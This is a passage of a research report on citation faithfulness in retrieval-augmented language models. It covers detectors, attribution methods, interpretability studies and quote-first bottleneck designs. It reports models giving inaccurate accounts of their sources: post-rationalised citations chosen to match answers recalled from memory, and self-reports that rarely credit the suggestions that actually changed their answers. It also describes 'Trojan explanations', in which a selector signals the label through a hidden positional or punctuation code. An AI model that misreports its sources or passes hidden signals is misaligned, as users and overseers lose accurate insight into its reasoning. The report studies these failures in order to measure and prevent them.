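### Why entailment checks did no better than chance

Abbas and colleagues next asked whether an entailment model could identify the claims that came from memory. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that the method rates a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

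Four entailment models, each applied to the output of six language models, averaged 0.53. Checking only the cited passage gave the same result for Qwen2.5 7B. Its claims from memory had a higher average entailment score (0.33) than its claims from the passages (0.21).

The researchers call the failure structural because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so a check for agreement is bound to pass. That explains ordinary use, when the film is from 1977 in both memory and source, but not this experiment, in which the program had removed 1977 from every passage. No citation could agree with the claim, yet the entailment models, which were reading the edited passages, failed to detect the mismatch between "1977" in the claim and "1952" in the text.

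These checkers are poor at numbers, as GPT-4 was when it judged salary figures. Searching the cited passage for the year would have worked far better. The passage contained the claimed number for 96.5% of the cited claims Qwen2.5 7B drew from the passages, but for none of its 35 claims from memory. So a better checker could catch many claims from memory that contradict the source, though not the ones that agree with it.

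### Can a better detector tell?

The researchers compared ten methods on the same claims. Most of the methods measure how the model's probabilities change when it loses some or all of the passages. Most are the researchers' own reimplementations, and none was designed for this purpose.

| What the method measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The disputed number, with and without the passages (two methods) | 0.79 |
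| The whole sentence, with and without the passages (two methods) | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| The effect of removing or keeping individual passages (four methods) | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage entails the claim | 0.51 |
| A rule for choosing between memory and retrieved text (TrustMargin) | 0.46 |

One way to make the comparison in the top row is

contrast = log P(number | question, passages, answer so far) − log P(number | question, answer so far)

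If the model was already confident of "1977" before it saw any passages, the passages add little and the contrast is small, which suggests that the model answered from memory. Averaging over the sentence weakens the signal because only one of its dozen or so tokens carries the disputed fact.

Removing one passage at a time works less well because several passages often give the same year, so the others still supply it. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model where the researchers ran it in full. A passage's contribution to the probability of a claim doesn't show where the claim came from.

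Even the best methods mostly detect what a model knows. For Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers separated the claims it could have made with no passages from those it couldn't:

| | Repeated the original number | Followed the edited passages |
|---|---|---|
| Could give the number without passages (220 claims) | 29 | 191 |
| Could not (205 claims) | 6 | 199 |

Knowing a fact makes the model about four times as likely to answer from memory. But a detector that flagged every known fact would be wrong 87% of the time, because the model usually accepted the false number. For the same reason, even with the researchers' best signal, fewer than half the flagged claims had come from memory at every setting.

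### When memory and source agree

The 191 claims in that table are hard to interpret. The model could produce each correct number from memory, but it wrote the false one when the passages contradicted it. This shows that the model usually follows the passages when they openly conflict with its memory. It doesn't show which source the number came from in the original run, where the two agreed.

There are four possibilities for a film from 1977 that an edit moves to 1952:

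| Where the model first got 1977 | After the edit it writes | The test's label | Is the label right about the first answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passages | 1952 | Passages | Yes |
| The passages | 1977, because 1952 looks wrong | Memory | No |
| Memory | 1977 | Memory | Yes |
| Memory | 1952, because the odd date catches its attention | Passages | No |

Nobody knows how common the two mistaken cases are. If the case in the last row is common, the test misses much of the post-rationalisation it was meant to find. The missed cases are also the ones where the citation looks best, because the source confirms the claim.

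Removing the information instead of contradicting it avoids the conflict. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) did this with suggested answers. A model answered a question that came with a suggested answer, such as a user's guess, and then wrote a final line naming whatever it had relied on. The researchers reran the question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the suggested answer came back at most once, and as non-influential if it came back at least three times.

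They then scored whether the model credited the suggestion when it had mattered and only then:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited)

Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. Nine of them credited at most 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of those that hadn't changed its answers, for a score of about 0.53. When given passages written to argue for a wrong answer, an untrained Qwen3-8B also often credited a passage that hadn't affected its answer. So asking a model which source it used is a poor substitute for testing whether the source changed its answer.

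Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that when removing something leaves the answer unchanged, this doesn't show that the model ignored it. The same limit applies to deleting a quote.

### What might change if the quote came first?

None of these experiments used quote-first prompts, so their rates don't apply to that method. In the planting test, the model had already written "Heath Ledger plays the Joker" when it chose a citation, so it could match those words against the passages. A quote-first model hasn't written an answer when it chooses a quote. It could still match on "Joker" and "Batman" from the question, or on an answer it had settled on while reasoning, but the shortcut in the planting test should be weaker.

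A verbatim quote would also expose the mistake, while a citation to passage 4 doesn't show which words led the model to cite it. If a quote-first model made the same mistake, the user might see "Heath Ledger plays the" as the evidence, cut off before the character's name. A few lines of plot summary about Robin would look just as odd. The user could reject either quote without opening the source.

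Quoting first would similarly help the value substitution test. If a model copied "1952" into its quote and then answered 1977, the contradiction would be visible, and a program could detect it by comparing the two numbers. But copying also puts the false date right before the answer, and the experiments with edited reasoning suggest that models often repeat what they have just written. Models that quote first might therefore answer from memory less often in this test, but also repeat more of the source's errors. Both predictions would be easy to check by running the same edited passages with a quote-first prompt.

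Quoting first would not show whether the model used the passage in the case of the unedited film. The source gives the date as 1977, and the model would quote that date and answer 1977 whether it took the answer from the quote or chose the quote to match a date it already knew. The text is the same in both cases, so any difference is in the computation that produced it.

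## What happens inside a model when it copies or cites a passage?

Researchers who have a model's weights can record its computation and alter it while the model writes.

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates the list in a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with two parts. The first part contains 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head gives every token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The second part, a feed-forward network (MLP), processes each token separately and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge.

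### Heads that copy

A few attention heads do most of the copying. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long text, had models repeat it, and counted how often each head's highest attention weight fell on the word the model was writing. For 3% to 6% of heads, this happened on at least a tenth of the hidden sentence. In one example, the hidden sentence was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With the copying heads switched off, the model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. Switching off random heads had much less effect.

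Copying exact words and copying meaning use partly different attention heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) switched off 32 of the heads that copy token by token in Llama-2-7B. The model then paraphrased a sentence it had previously copied exactly, changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and reordering the rest. Weak token-copying heads might explain why some models present paraphrases as quotes, but this experiment didn't test that.

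### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that determine whether it adds a citation. They gave it one document and a short factual question. The prompt told it to use the document and write "[1]" after the fact if the document was relevant, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. This is a cite-after procedure.

The researchers ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. For the capital of Uganda, the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". The irrelevant one had the same structure but different names, as in "Lima is the capital of Peru". The model can answer "Kampala" both times, so the researchers looked at the token after the answer, which is an opening bracket if the model cites and a full stop if it doesn't. They measured the model's tendency to cite as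 its raw score for the bracket minus its raw score for the full stop.

They then used activation patching, which copies the numbers at one place in the computation from one run into the other. The effect of a patch is

score = (preference after the patch − preference with the irrelevant document) / (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

Suppose the preference is +4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one. If copying one head's output from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises the preference from −4 to −2, the score is 2/8, which means the patch restores a quarter of the difference.

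No single head controls citing. Replacing the output of one head in layer 15 with its output from the irrelevant run removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but patching a single head in the other direction typically restored only 10% to 30% of it. The model seems to cite only when several conditions all hold, so breaking one is enough to stop it. The important components include an MLP in the first layer, many heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20, and a few later ones that raise the bracket's score above the full stop's.

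#### Matching names

Copying the model's internal numbers at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is the same in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks the name as one that also appears in the document. They also expected the answer word to be one of the places that most affect the citation if the model cites a document because it used it. It wasn't, and they suggest that the model may decide whether to cite in parallel with answering.

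The evidence for name matching is good, but it doesn't show that matching is all the model does. The irrelevant document changes both the country and the answer, so the comparison can't show whether the model checks for the right name or the right fact. A document saying that Lake Victoria borders Uganda would separate the two, because it has the name but not the capital. In the relevant document, "Kampala" also comes before "Uganda", so the numbers at "Uganda" may already include information about Kampala that also reaches the question.

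The answer word also matters. The same study reports a cluster of effects at the end of the answer and describes a correct answer as necessary for citing. The researchers didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they couldn't check how much that process overlaps with citing.

#### Turning citation up and down

Van Dort and Heuss next scaled the outputs of the important components. A factor of 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. A factor of 0.6, applied to a stricter selection of components, removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. Over the full set of questions, amplification added some unwarranted citations along with the correct ones, and a factor of 1.1 gave the best balance. Amplification mostly makes the model more likely to cite, which doesn't make any particular citation more faithful.

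The researchers also tested the same components on 6,808 HotpotQA questions, which come with several documents. The model had to cite every document the question required and no others. It did so 0.1% of the time normally and 2.4% of the time with a factor of 1.2. With a factor of 1.3, responses with both a correct answer and correct citations rose from 4 to 124, still under 2% of the total. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the count missed citations in other formats, such as "from Document 1".

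Amplification also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. This suggests that some of the components help the model both answer and cite, which is hard to explain if answering and citing are separate processes.

### Finding the answer without using it

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) studied how models answer questions, rather than how they cite. They looked for the circuit, or set of components that matter most, when a model answers from a text and when it answers from memory.

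Researchers changed a fact in the text to make models answer from the text, for example by moving Seattle's Space Needle to New York. They replaced the fact with a dash when they wanted models to answer from memory. One text described the mountain Vinson Massif as "Located in —", and the model had to supply "Antarctica" itself.

In three small models, patching about 10 attention heads was enough to nearly eliminate answers drawn from the text. Doing the same for answers from memory required patching more than 30 heads, and MLPs mattered more for these answers. The circuits for the two kinds of answer shared few components.

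In each model, one attention head in the text circuit put most of its attention weight on the answer's location. Basu and colleagues used this head to identify the source sentence, which was more accurate than asking the model for its source. They found similar heads in Llama-3-70B, a much larger model.

However, the head also attended strongly to the dash when the model answered from memory. For Vinson Massif, it would attend to the place after "Located in" even though "Antarctica" came from the model's weights. If an interface highlighted text according to this head, a user would reasonably take the highlighted passage for the source of the answer.

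The experiment shows that a head can locate where an answer should be even when the answer comes from somewhere else, so high attention to a passage is weak evidence that the model used it. But because the dash left no answer there for the model to use or ignore, the experiment doesn't show a model finding the correct fact in a text and then recalling it from memory anyway.

Strengthening attention can still make a model use a passage. When the researchers multiplied the highest attention scores tenfold in three layers, the models answered from the text on 92% of the questions they had previously answered from memory. The only answer in the text was a dash, so the models presumably output that. In a separate test on ordinary questions, adding the passage selected by the attention head to the prompt, which is similar to quoting before answering, raised accuracy by up to 9%.

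The split between text and memory may also be less stable than these circuits suggest. Fouilhé and colleagues describe experiments in which heads that favoured the text and heads that favoured memory switched roles when the strength of the conflict between text and memory changed slightly.

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) measured two Llama models as they wrote citations in long reports. The MLPs generally made larger changes at correct citations than at incorrect ones, perhaps because what the model remembered matched what it had read. MLP activity therefore doesn't mean that a citation is bad. The paper's best detector of incorrect citations had an AUROC of 0.74, and only a third of the citations it flagged in the larger model were incorrect. "Incorrect" here means unsupported, so the detector doesn't test whether the model used the document.

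### ContextCite

ContextCite doesn't look at attention at all. It deletes text and recomputes the answer's probability, but it deletes several random parts of the source together instead of one at a time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues usually treat each sentence as one part and remove it with probability 1/2, so a typical test version has about half the source. They then fit a linear model:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

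Here p is the probability of the original answer, and each v is 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if it isn't. Each weight w is that sentence's score. The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which suits a linear model better than p does because it has no upper or lower limit.

The minutes about the roof have three sentences, which name the contractor, give the start date and mention the treasurer's absence. Suppose the answer is "12 May" and the sentence about the treasurer makes no difference. These are invented probabilities:

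| Contractor sentence | Date sentence | P("12 May") | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.98 | 3.9 |
| Removed | Present | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Present | Removed | 0.01 | −4.6 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.01 | −4.6 |

If every combination occurs equally often, a sentence's weight is the average log-odds when it is included minus the average when it is left out. For the date sentence, that is 3.05 − (−4.6), or about 7.6, so including it multiplies the odds of "12 May" by roughly 2,000. The contractor sentence has a weight of 0.8 because it helps show what "work" refers to, and the treasurer sentence has a weight of 0.

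ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a method that shrinks them all and sets the smallest to zero. If it reduced each weight here by 0.5, the scores would be 7.1, 0.3 and 0. LASSO works well because most answers depend on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random versions were enough for a source with 98 sentences.

Removing several sentences at once also helps when a fact is repeated, a case where tests that remove one passage at a time fail. If the minutes gave the date twice, random removal would sometimes take out both sentences, so each would get a positive weight. But if ten sentences gave the date, only one version in 1,024 would omit all ten, and ContextCite would probably miss their influence.

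Facts the model already knows cause the same problem, which helps explain why ContextCite did no better than chance at identifying claims the model made from memory.

#### Checking attention against removal

On questions and news summaries, ContextCite predicted the effects of removing sentences at least as well as the methods it was compared with. One of those methods, averaging attention over all the heads, did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so its reliability may depend on the model.

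ContextCite's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, since 32 versions take about 32 times as much as writing the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces this with a method called AT2, which removes random text from 2,000 training examples and finds the combination of attention heads that best predicts the effects. On a new answer, AT2 needs only the attention weights, and it performed about as well as ContextCite's approach with many removals. Attention was useful evidence here because the researchers had calibrated it against the effects of removing text.

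### Following the influence through a quote

ContextCite can give a misleading result for a quote-first answer. Suppose a model copies "Work will start on 12 May" from the minutes and then answers "12 May". ContextCite holds the model's earlier text fixed when it scores the answer, so the quote remains when the original sentence is removed from the minutes. The model can still read the date in the quote, so the sentence in the minutes gets a low score even if the answer originally came from it. The researchers describe the same problem in a simpler case, where a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then works out his age from that sentence.

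Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add the indirect route. Their method, CAGE, estimates how much each piece of generated text depends on the prompt and on earlier generated text, and multiplies the influences along each path. With one quote, the calculation is

total influence of the source = source → answer + (source → quote) × (quote → answer)

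If 20% of the influence on the answer comes directly from the minutes and 80% from the quote, and the quote comes entirely from the minutes, the total influence of the minutes is 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1. Counting only the direct route would give 0.2.

CAGE can't show how much of an answer came from memory, though, because it makes the influences on each piece of text add up to 1. An answer written entirely from memory would still have all its influence divided among the words in the prompt. CAGE also ignores negative influences, such as a sentence that makes the answer less likely.

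None of these studies of model internals used quote-first prompts. Most examined models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, often on questions that take only a few words to answer, so the results may not hold for current frontier models or for long answers.

The same tools could test quote-first answers. After a model has copied its quote, researchers could block attention from the answer to the minutes and leave the quote visible, then do the reverse. If the model answered "12 May" only when the quote was visible, the answer would depend on the quote. If it gave that answer both times, either source would be enough. Even the first result wouldn't show that the answer depends on the copied words alone, because the model computed its internal representation of the quote while it still had access to the minutes, and that representation may carry more information than the words themselves.

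## Can a system be built or trained so that its answer must rest on its quotes?

With an evidence bottleneck, the answering step sees the question and the extracted quotes but not the rest of the source:

source → quotes → answer

For the minutes about the roof, the answering step would receive "Work will start on 12 May" and nothing about the contractor or the treasurer. A sentence outside the quotes can then affect the answer only by changing which quotes the extraction step picks.

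### Training the two steps apart

The idea comes from work on text classifiers, such as programs that label a film review positive or negative. In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained two networks together, one to select words from a text and one to classify the text from those words alone. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues found this joint training unstable. On one set of short sentences, scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 depending on the random starting point.

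Their own method, FRESH, trains the parts separately:

1. Train a classifier on full texts, and use its attention weights or gradients (how sensitive its output is to each word) to score the words.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring run of words, up to a fixed length.
3. Train a new classifier that only ever sees the words kept in step 2.

The scores in step 1 may poorly explain the first classifier's decision. This doesn't affect the guarantee, which is only that anything the classifier in step 3 used was in the extract.

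These are macro-F1 scores for the best variant of each method:

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Topic of news stories | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Findings of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| True or false answers about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

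FRESH loses little performance on long texts but much more on single sentences. These sentences average 17 words, so a 20% extract is three or four words.

Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify the texts from the extracts. For film reviews, people were right 92% of the time with FRESH's continuous extracts and 84% with random ones. For the true-or-false questions, the closest of these tasks to question answering, they were right 69% and 65% of the time, compared with 87% for extracts that people had marked. So a classifier can keep nearly all of its score with extracts that help people little more than random ones do.

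Jain and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in their guarantee, both of which turn out to matter: it doesn't explain why the extractor chose a span or how the classifier used it.

### When the selection gives away the answer

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways a system can produce its answer from its quotes alone and still mislead people about its reasons.

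One problem is that the selector can classify the text itself and pass the label to the classifier through a hidden code. For example, it could highlight words near the beginning of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones, and the classifier could learn to read the label from the position of the highlight. The classifier would still receive only the highlighted words, but it would not use their meaning. The selector could also highlight commas for one class and full stops for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg call these "Trojan explanations".

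To see whether real systems leave room for this, they trained a separate model to predict each system's decision from the pattern of selected positions, without any of the words:

| Dataset | Chance | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 50.0% | 69.1% | 54.2% |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0% | 60.8% | 58.4% |
| News topics | 25.0% | 41.4% | 35.4% |
| Findings of clinical trials | 33.3% | 33.5% | 38.9% |

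Jacovi and Goldberg say this shows that nothing guarantees the classifiers ignored the pattern, but doesn't prove they used it. The 69.1% could have an innocent explanation, for instance that people who liked a film tend to put their verdict in a different place from people who hated it. Separate training seems to help on IMDB, as expected when the extractor gets no feedback from the classifier, but it didn't remove the signal. On clinical trials, FRESH's pattern was the more revealing one.

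In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) had a selector pick about 10% of each beer review without regard to its content, then trained a classifier on these extracts. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same extracts, so they contained little real sentiment. Some of the 95% was probably memorisation, since the first classifier did much worse on new reviews. But a selector trained jointly with such a classifier learns from the classifier's success, and can end up reinforcing whatever accidental pattern it has learned. In one of their examples, the whole extract for a positive review was a full stop.

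As a remedy, they train an attacker to find fragments of a negative review that the classifier will label positive, and fragments of a positive review that it will label negative. The classifier then learns to treat those fragments as uninformative. On reviews of a beer's appearance, with extracts limited to about 10% of the text, this raised the F1 score for overlap between the extracts and the words people had marked from 48.8 to 57.8.

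When the extracting and answering steps are two prompted calls to a language model, there has been little opportunity for a code to develop between them, in which the choice of quotes signals the answer. Training the two steps together and rewarding only correct answers increases that risk. This kind of reward produced no measurable improvement in search agents' citations.

### When the selector has already decided

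The other failure needs no code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine this review:

> Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short.

The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and has also learned from human examples that people don't cite such words as reasons. It picks the label "negative" because of "Iran" but sends the word "disappointed" to the classifier, which then also predicts "negative". If the film had been about Hawaii, the label would have been positive.

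In another invented case, a long, mixed review of a book holder calls it nice, sturdy, too expensive and too big for a small desk. If the selector passes on only the word "nice", the classifier has nothing left to decide. Passing on the main points for and against would leave the decision to the classifier, and a user would learn more from that extract.

Liu and colleagues say the bottleneck guarantees that unselected text contributes nothing to the prediction. That is true only of the classifying step, because "Iran" determined the label without reaching the classifier. This is post-rationalisation, even though the system quotes first. It is probably a minor worry when the question is what date the work starts, since there is one sentence to copy, but it is a serious one when the question is whether a set of trials shows that a drug works and the source contains sentences on both sides.

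Automatic checks can miss this too. *Have We Learned to Explain?* proposed EVAL-X, which judges an extract with an evaluator trained to predict labels from any part of the input. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a program that took the labels a model had already given and picked out words statistically associated with each one. EVAL-X accepted these extracts at every length tested from 10 to 100 tokens, although the program had no other information about the model.

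A more direct test would be to edit the unquoted text and rerun both steps. If changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" makes the system quote "Interesting" and answer "positive", then a word outside the quotes determined the answer.

### Predict, select, then verify

Jacovi and Goldberg propose giving up the claim that the extract produced the decision. Their alternative has three steps:

1. The model makes a prediction from the full text.
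2. A selector picks an extract.
3. The same model classifies the extract alone, and the system accepts it only if the prediction is unchanged.

The model makes its decision before the extract is chosen, so a selector can't influence the decision and accuracy can't fall. With FRESH, by contrast, the error rate nearly doubled on single sentences. The user gets a weaker but true claim, that the model reaches the same decision when shown only the extracted words. In this report's terms, this is a cite-after method.

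The same method can expose a bad decision. In one example, a model classified a business story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. Given the body of the story without the headline, it chose business. Restoring any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to change its answer.

A developer could run this check on a language model's answer with one more call. It would catch a quote that doesn't contain the answer, but only if the model can't produce the answer on its own. It would catch nothing in the Chrysler Building example, because the model gives the same answer whatever the quote is.

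### Separating the quotes from memory

That problem barely arises for FRESH, because a classifier can't have memorized the verdict of a review it has never seen. A language model behind a bottleneck can still answer from memory, and some designs encourage it to. The evidence-extraction prompt in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) ends with an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge if the passages don't help, although in that step the software stops the model before it answers. That instruction makes sense if the aim is correct answers, but it permits answering from memory, which a bottleneck is supposed to prevent.

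To find out how much the quotes matter, one can give the answering step the same questions with no quotes, with the real quotes, and with quotes in which someone has changed the relevant fact. These results for two systems are invented:

| What the answering step sees | System A: original answer | System A: altered answer | System B: original answer | System B: altered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
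| No quotes | 40% | 1% | 85% | 1% |
| Real quotes | 90% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Altered quotes | 12% | 76% | 70% | 18% |

An ordinary evaluation would report 90% for both. Two differences separate them:

benefit of quotes = P(original answer | real quotes) − P(original answer | no quotes)

effect of altering them = P(altered answer | altered quotes) − P(altered answer | no quotes)

These are 50 and 75 points for system A and 5 and 17 for system B, so system B's answers depend little on its quotes. Answers that fit neither column, such as abstentions, also need counting.

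The condition without quotes needs its own instructions. If the prompt still says to answer only from the quotes, a model that follows instructions will abstain, and the test will underestimate how much it can recall. The altered quotes don't conflict with a document in the prompt, but they can still conflict with the model's memory, so some of system A's 76% may be answers that it would otherwise have recalled.

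This comparison would expose a hidden code, because an answer based on punctuation wouldn't change when the fact did. But it would miss a selector that picks quotes to fit an answer it has already reached. The second step would still answer "negative" because of the word "disappointed", and editing that word to "delighted" would change the answer.

### What the answering step can no longer see

Suppose the minutes continue, "The date is provisional until the council grants a permit." If the extraction step copies only the sentence about 12 May, the answer will be "12 May". The quote is verbatim, it supports the answer, and the answer depends on it, but a homeowner who books a week off work based on that answer won't know that the date could change. If the prompt had included the full minutes, the model might have mentioned the permit.

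Bottlenecks are therefore riskiest where qualifications matter most, as with the start date missing from the aspirin quote in the clinical guideline study.

The danger is smaller if the system extracts more text or shows the text around each quote, as "Attribute First, then Generate" did, but either change weakens the bottleneck. A designer could instead have the extraction step look for exceptions, conditions and contrary statements, and let the answering step request more quotes when it can't resolve something. A designer could also add a separate checker that reads the full source and can reject an answer but not rewrite it. The checker could then reject a misleading answer because of the permit sentence, without giving the answering step another source to draw on.

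### Training a model to depend on its source

Training might achieve some of this without hiding the source, though none of the three recent methods below quotes before answering. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) improves citations attached after each statement. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CopyPasteLLM, which trains models to put copied text in the answer itself. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces RHIO, which trains on answers from a model whose copying heads are switched off. RHIO's answers contain no quotes or citations.

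| Method | Tested for support? | Tested for accuracy? | Tested for causal dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCite | Yes | Yes | It is part of the reward, but not of the main results |
| CopyPasteLLM | Yes, for the prompts that produce its training data | Yes | On the source, using false passages, but not on the copied words |
| RHIO | Yes | Partly, by comparison with reference answers | No |

#### SelfCite

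SelfCite turns the deletion test into a reward. Let r be a statement, C the source and E the sentences that the statement cites:

necessity = log P(r | C) − log P(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C)

reward = necessity + sufficiency = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C without E)

The invented probabilities from the ContextCite example show how it works for "12 May":

| Cited sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency | Reward |
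|---|---|---|---|
| The date | 4.6 | −0.1 | 4.5 |
| The contractor | 0.1 | −4.6 | −4.5 |
| Both | 4.6 | 0.0 | 4.6 |

The reward is clearly higher for citing the right sentence than the wrong one, but slightly higher still for citing both. Because this favored longer citations, Chuang and colleagues had to cap citation length and pad the rejected training examples with random citations. Training without the padding lowered the citation F1 on HotpotQA from 64.1 to 60.5, while training with it raised F1 to 71.5.

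The starting model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B that already cited sentences. For each statement, it wrote ten candidate citations and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised average citation F1 over five datasets from 73.8 to 77.5, with GPT-4o judging support. Training the model to prefer the winning citations, and then choosing among candidates again, raised F1 to 79.1. Answer correctness barely changed, from 69.6 to 69.8 after training.

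Choosing among candidate citations leaves the statements unchanged, so it can make the citations point more accurately to whatever the model used, but it can't make the answer depend more on the source. For facts the model already knows, every candidate scores near zero, so the reward provides little training signal.

The reward in a quote-first system would need careful design, because a selector that had already classified the text as "positive" before choosing a quote could score very well on sufficiency by quoting "nice".

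#### CopyPasteLLM

Long and colleagues measure copying in two ways. Coverage is the share of the answer's tokens that lie in copied runs. Density is the sum of the squared lengths of those runs divided by the length of the answer, so it favours longer runs. A 12-token answer with one copied run of nine tokens has a coverage of 0.75 and a density of 6.75. If it instead has three copied runs of three tokens each, the coverage is the same but the density is 2.25.

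The researchers first prompted models to answer by reordering source sentences, by joining them with short connecting phrases, or by revising a draft until it copied enough of the source. The source generally supported these answers better than ordinary answers with citations, according to the scores, but the scores depend on the judge. For Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset, the reordered sentences scored 75% with one automatic checker and 95% with another. The researchers then used 365 questions to train models to prefer answers that copy heavily from the source.

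The main test pairs questions with passages that state something false, and counts an answer as correct if it follows the passage. On one such set, FaithEval, the trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.6%, compared with 68.1% for the best alternative. This is good evidence that the source affects the answer, but weaker evidence that copying is the cause, because the training also directly taught the model to follow the passage. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval, and the researchers added the correct answer to the best copied response and wrong answers to the others.

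The gains carried over to ConFiQA, another set of altered passages, which wasn't in the training data. The same model scored 72% to 84% there on three kinds of question, while the best alternative scored 16% to 50%. Average accuracy across three models also rose on unaltered passages, from 90.3% to 95.7%.

Long and colleagues also compared the model's most likely words with and without the passage. They concluded that training mainly reduces the influence of the model's memory and changes little about how it handles the passage. This is plausible, but they infer it partly from the shapes of clusters in two-dimensional plots.

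Whether this behaviour is desirable depends on the source. A model that accepts 93% of false passages will also accept an outdated guideline, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

#### RHIO

RHIO builds on retrieval heads, the attention heads that do most of a model's copying. When Huang and colleagues switched off 100 of them in Llama-2-7B, the support score of its answers fell from 80% to 36%. Switching off other heads at random had no significant effect. The mistakes the model made without its retrieval heads resembled its natural ones, with similar shares of invented, incomplete and inconsistent statements.

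They therefore used the damaged model to write bad examples. A second model learned to write supported answers after one tag and unsupported answers after another. At each token, the software combines the two:

final score = 1.2 × score with the "supported" tag − 0.2 × score with the "unsupported" tag

Suppose "12" scores 5 with the "supported" tag and 4 with the other tag, while "19" scores 4 and 5. The final scores are 5.2 and 3.8, so "12" now leads by 1.4 instead of 1.

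Across five datasets, the 7B model's support rose from 73.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 82.4%, matching GPT-4o. Human raters found 87.5% of the 13B model's answers fully supported, compared with 76.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Raters also thought the answers were more complete, but on one set of questions the 7B model covered 42% of the expected claims, down from 48%.

RHIO might raise these scores by making a model read its source more closely, as the way the bad examples were made suggests, or by teaching it to avoid the kinds of statements that tend to be unsupported. Changing a fact in the documents and counting how often the answer changes to match would distinguish the two explanations.

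#### Rewarding dependence on the quote

A more direct approach would train the answering step on altered quotes and reward it for following them. The closest attempt, preference training on edited checklists and code traces, had mixed effects. If this worked for quotes, the model would also follow inaccurate ones, so checking them by string matching before it answers would matter even more. The extraction step would need its own reward, such as one for including the evidence against the eventual answer. If it were rewarded only for correct answers, it could learn to send just a single word like "nice".
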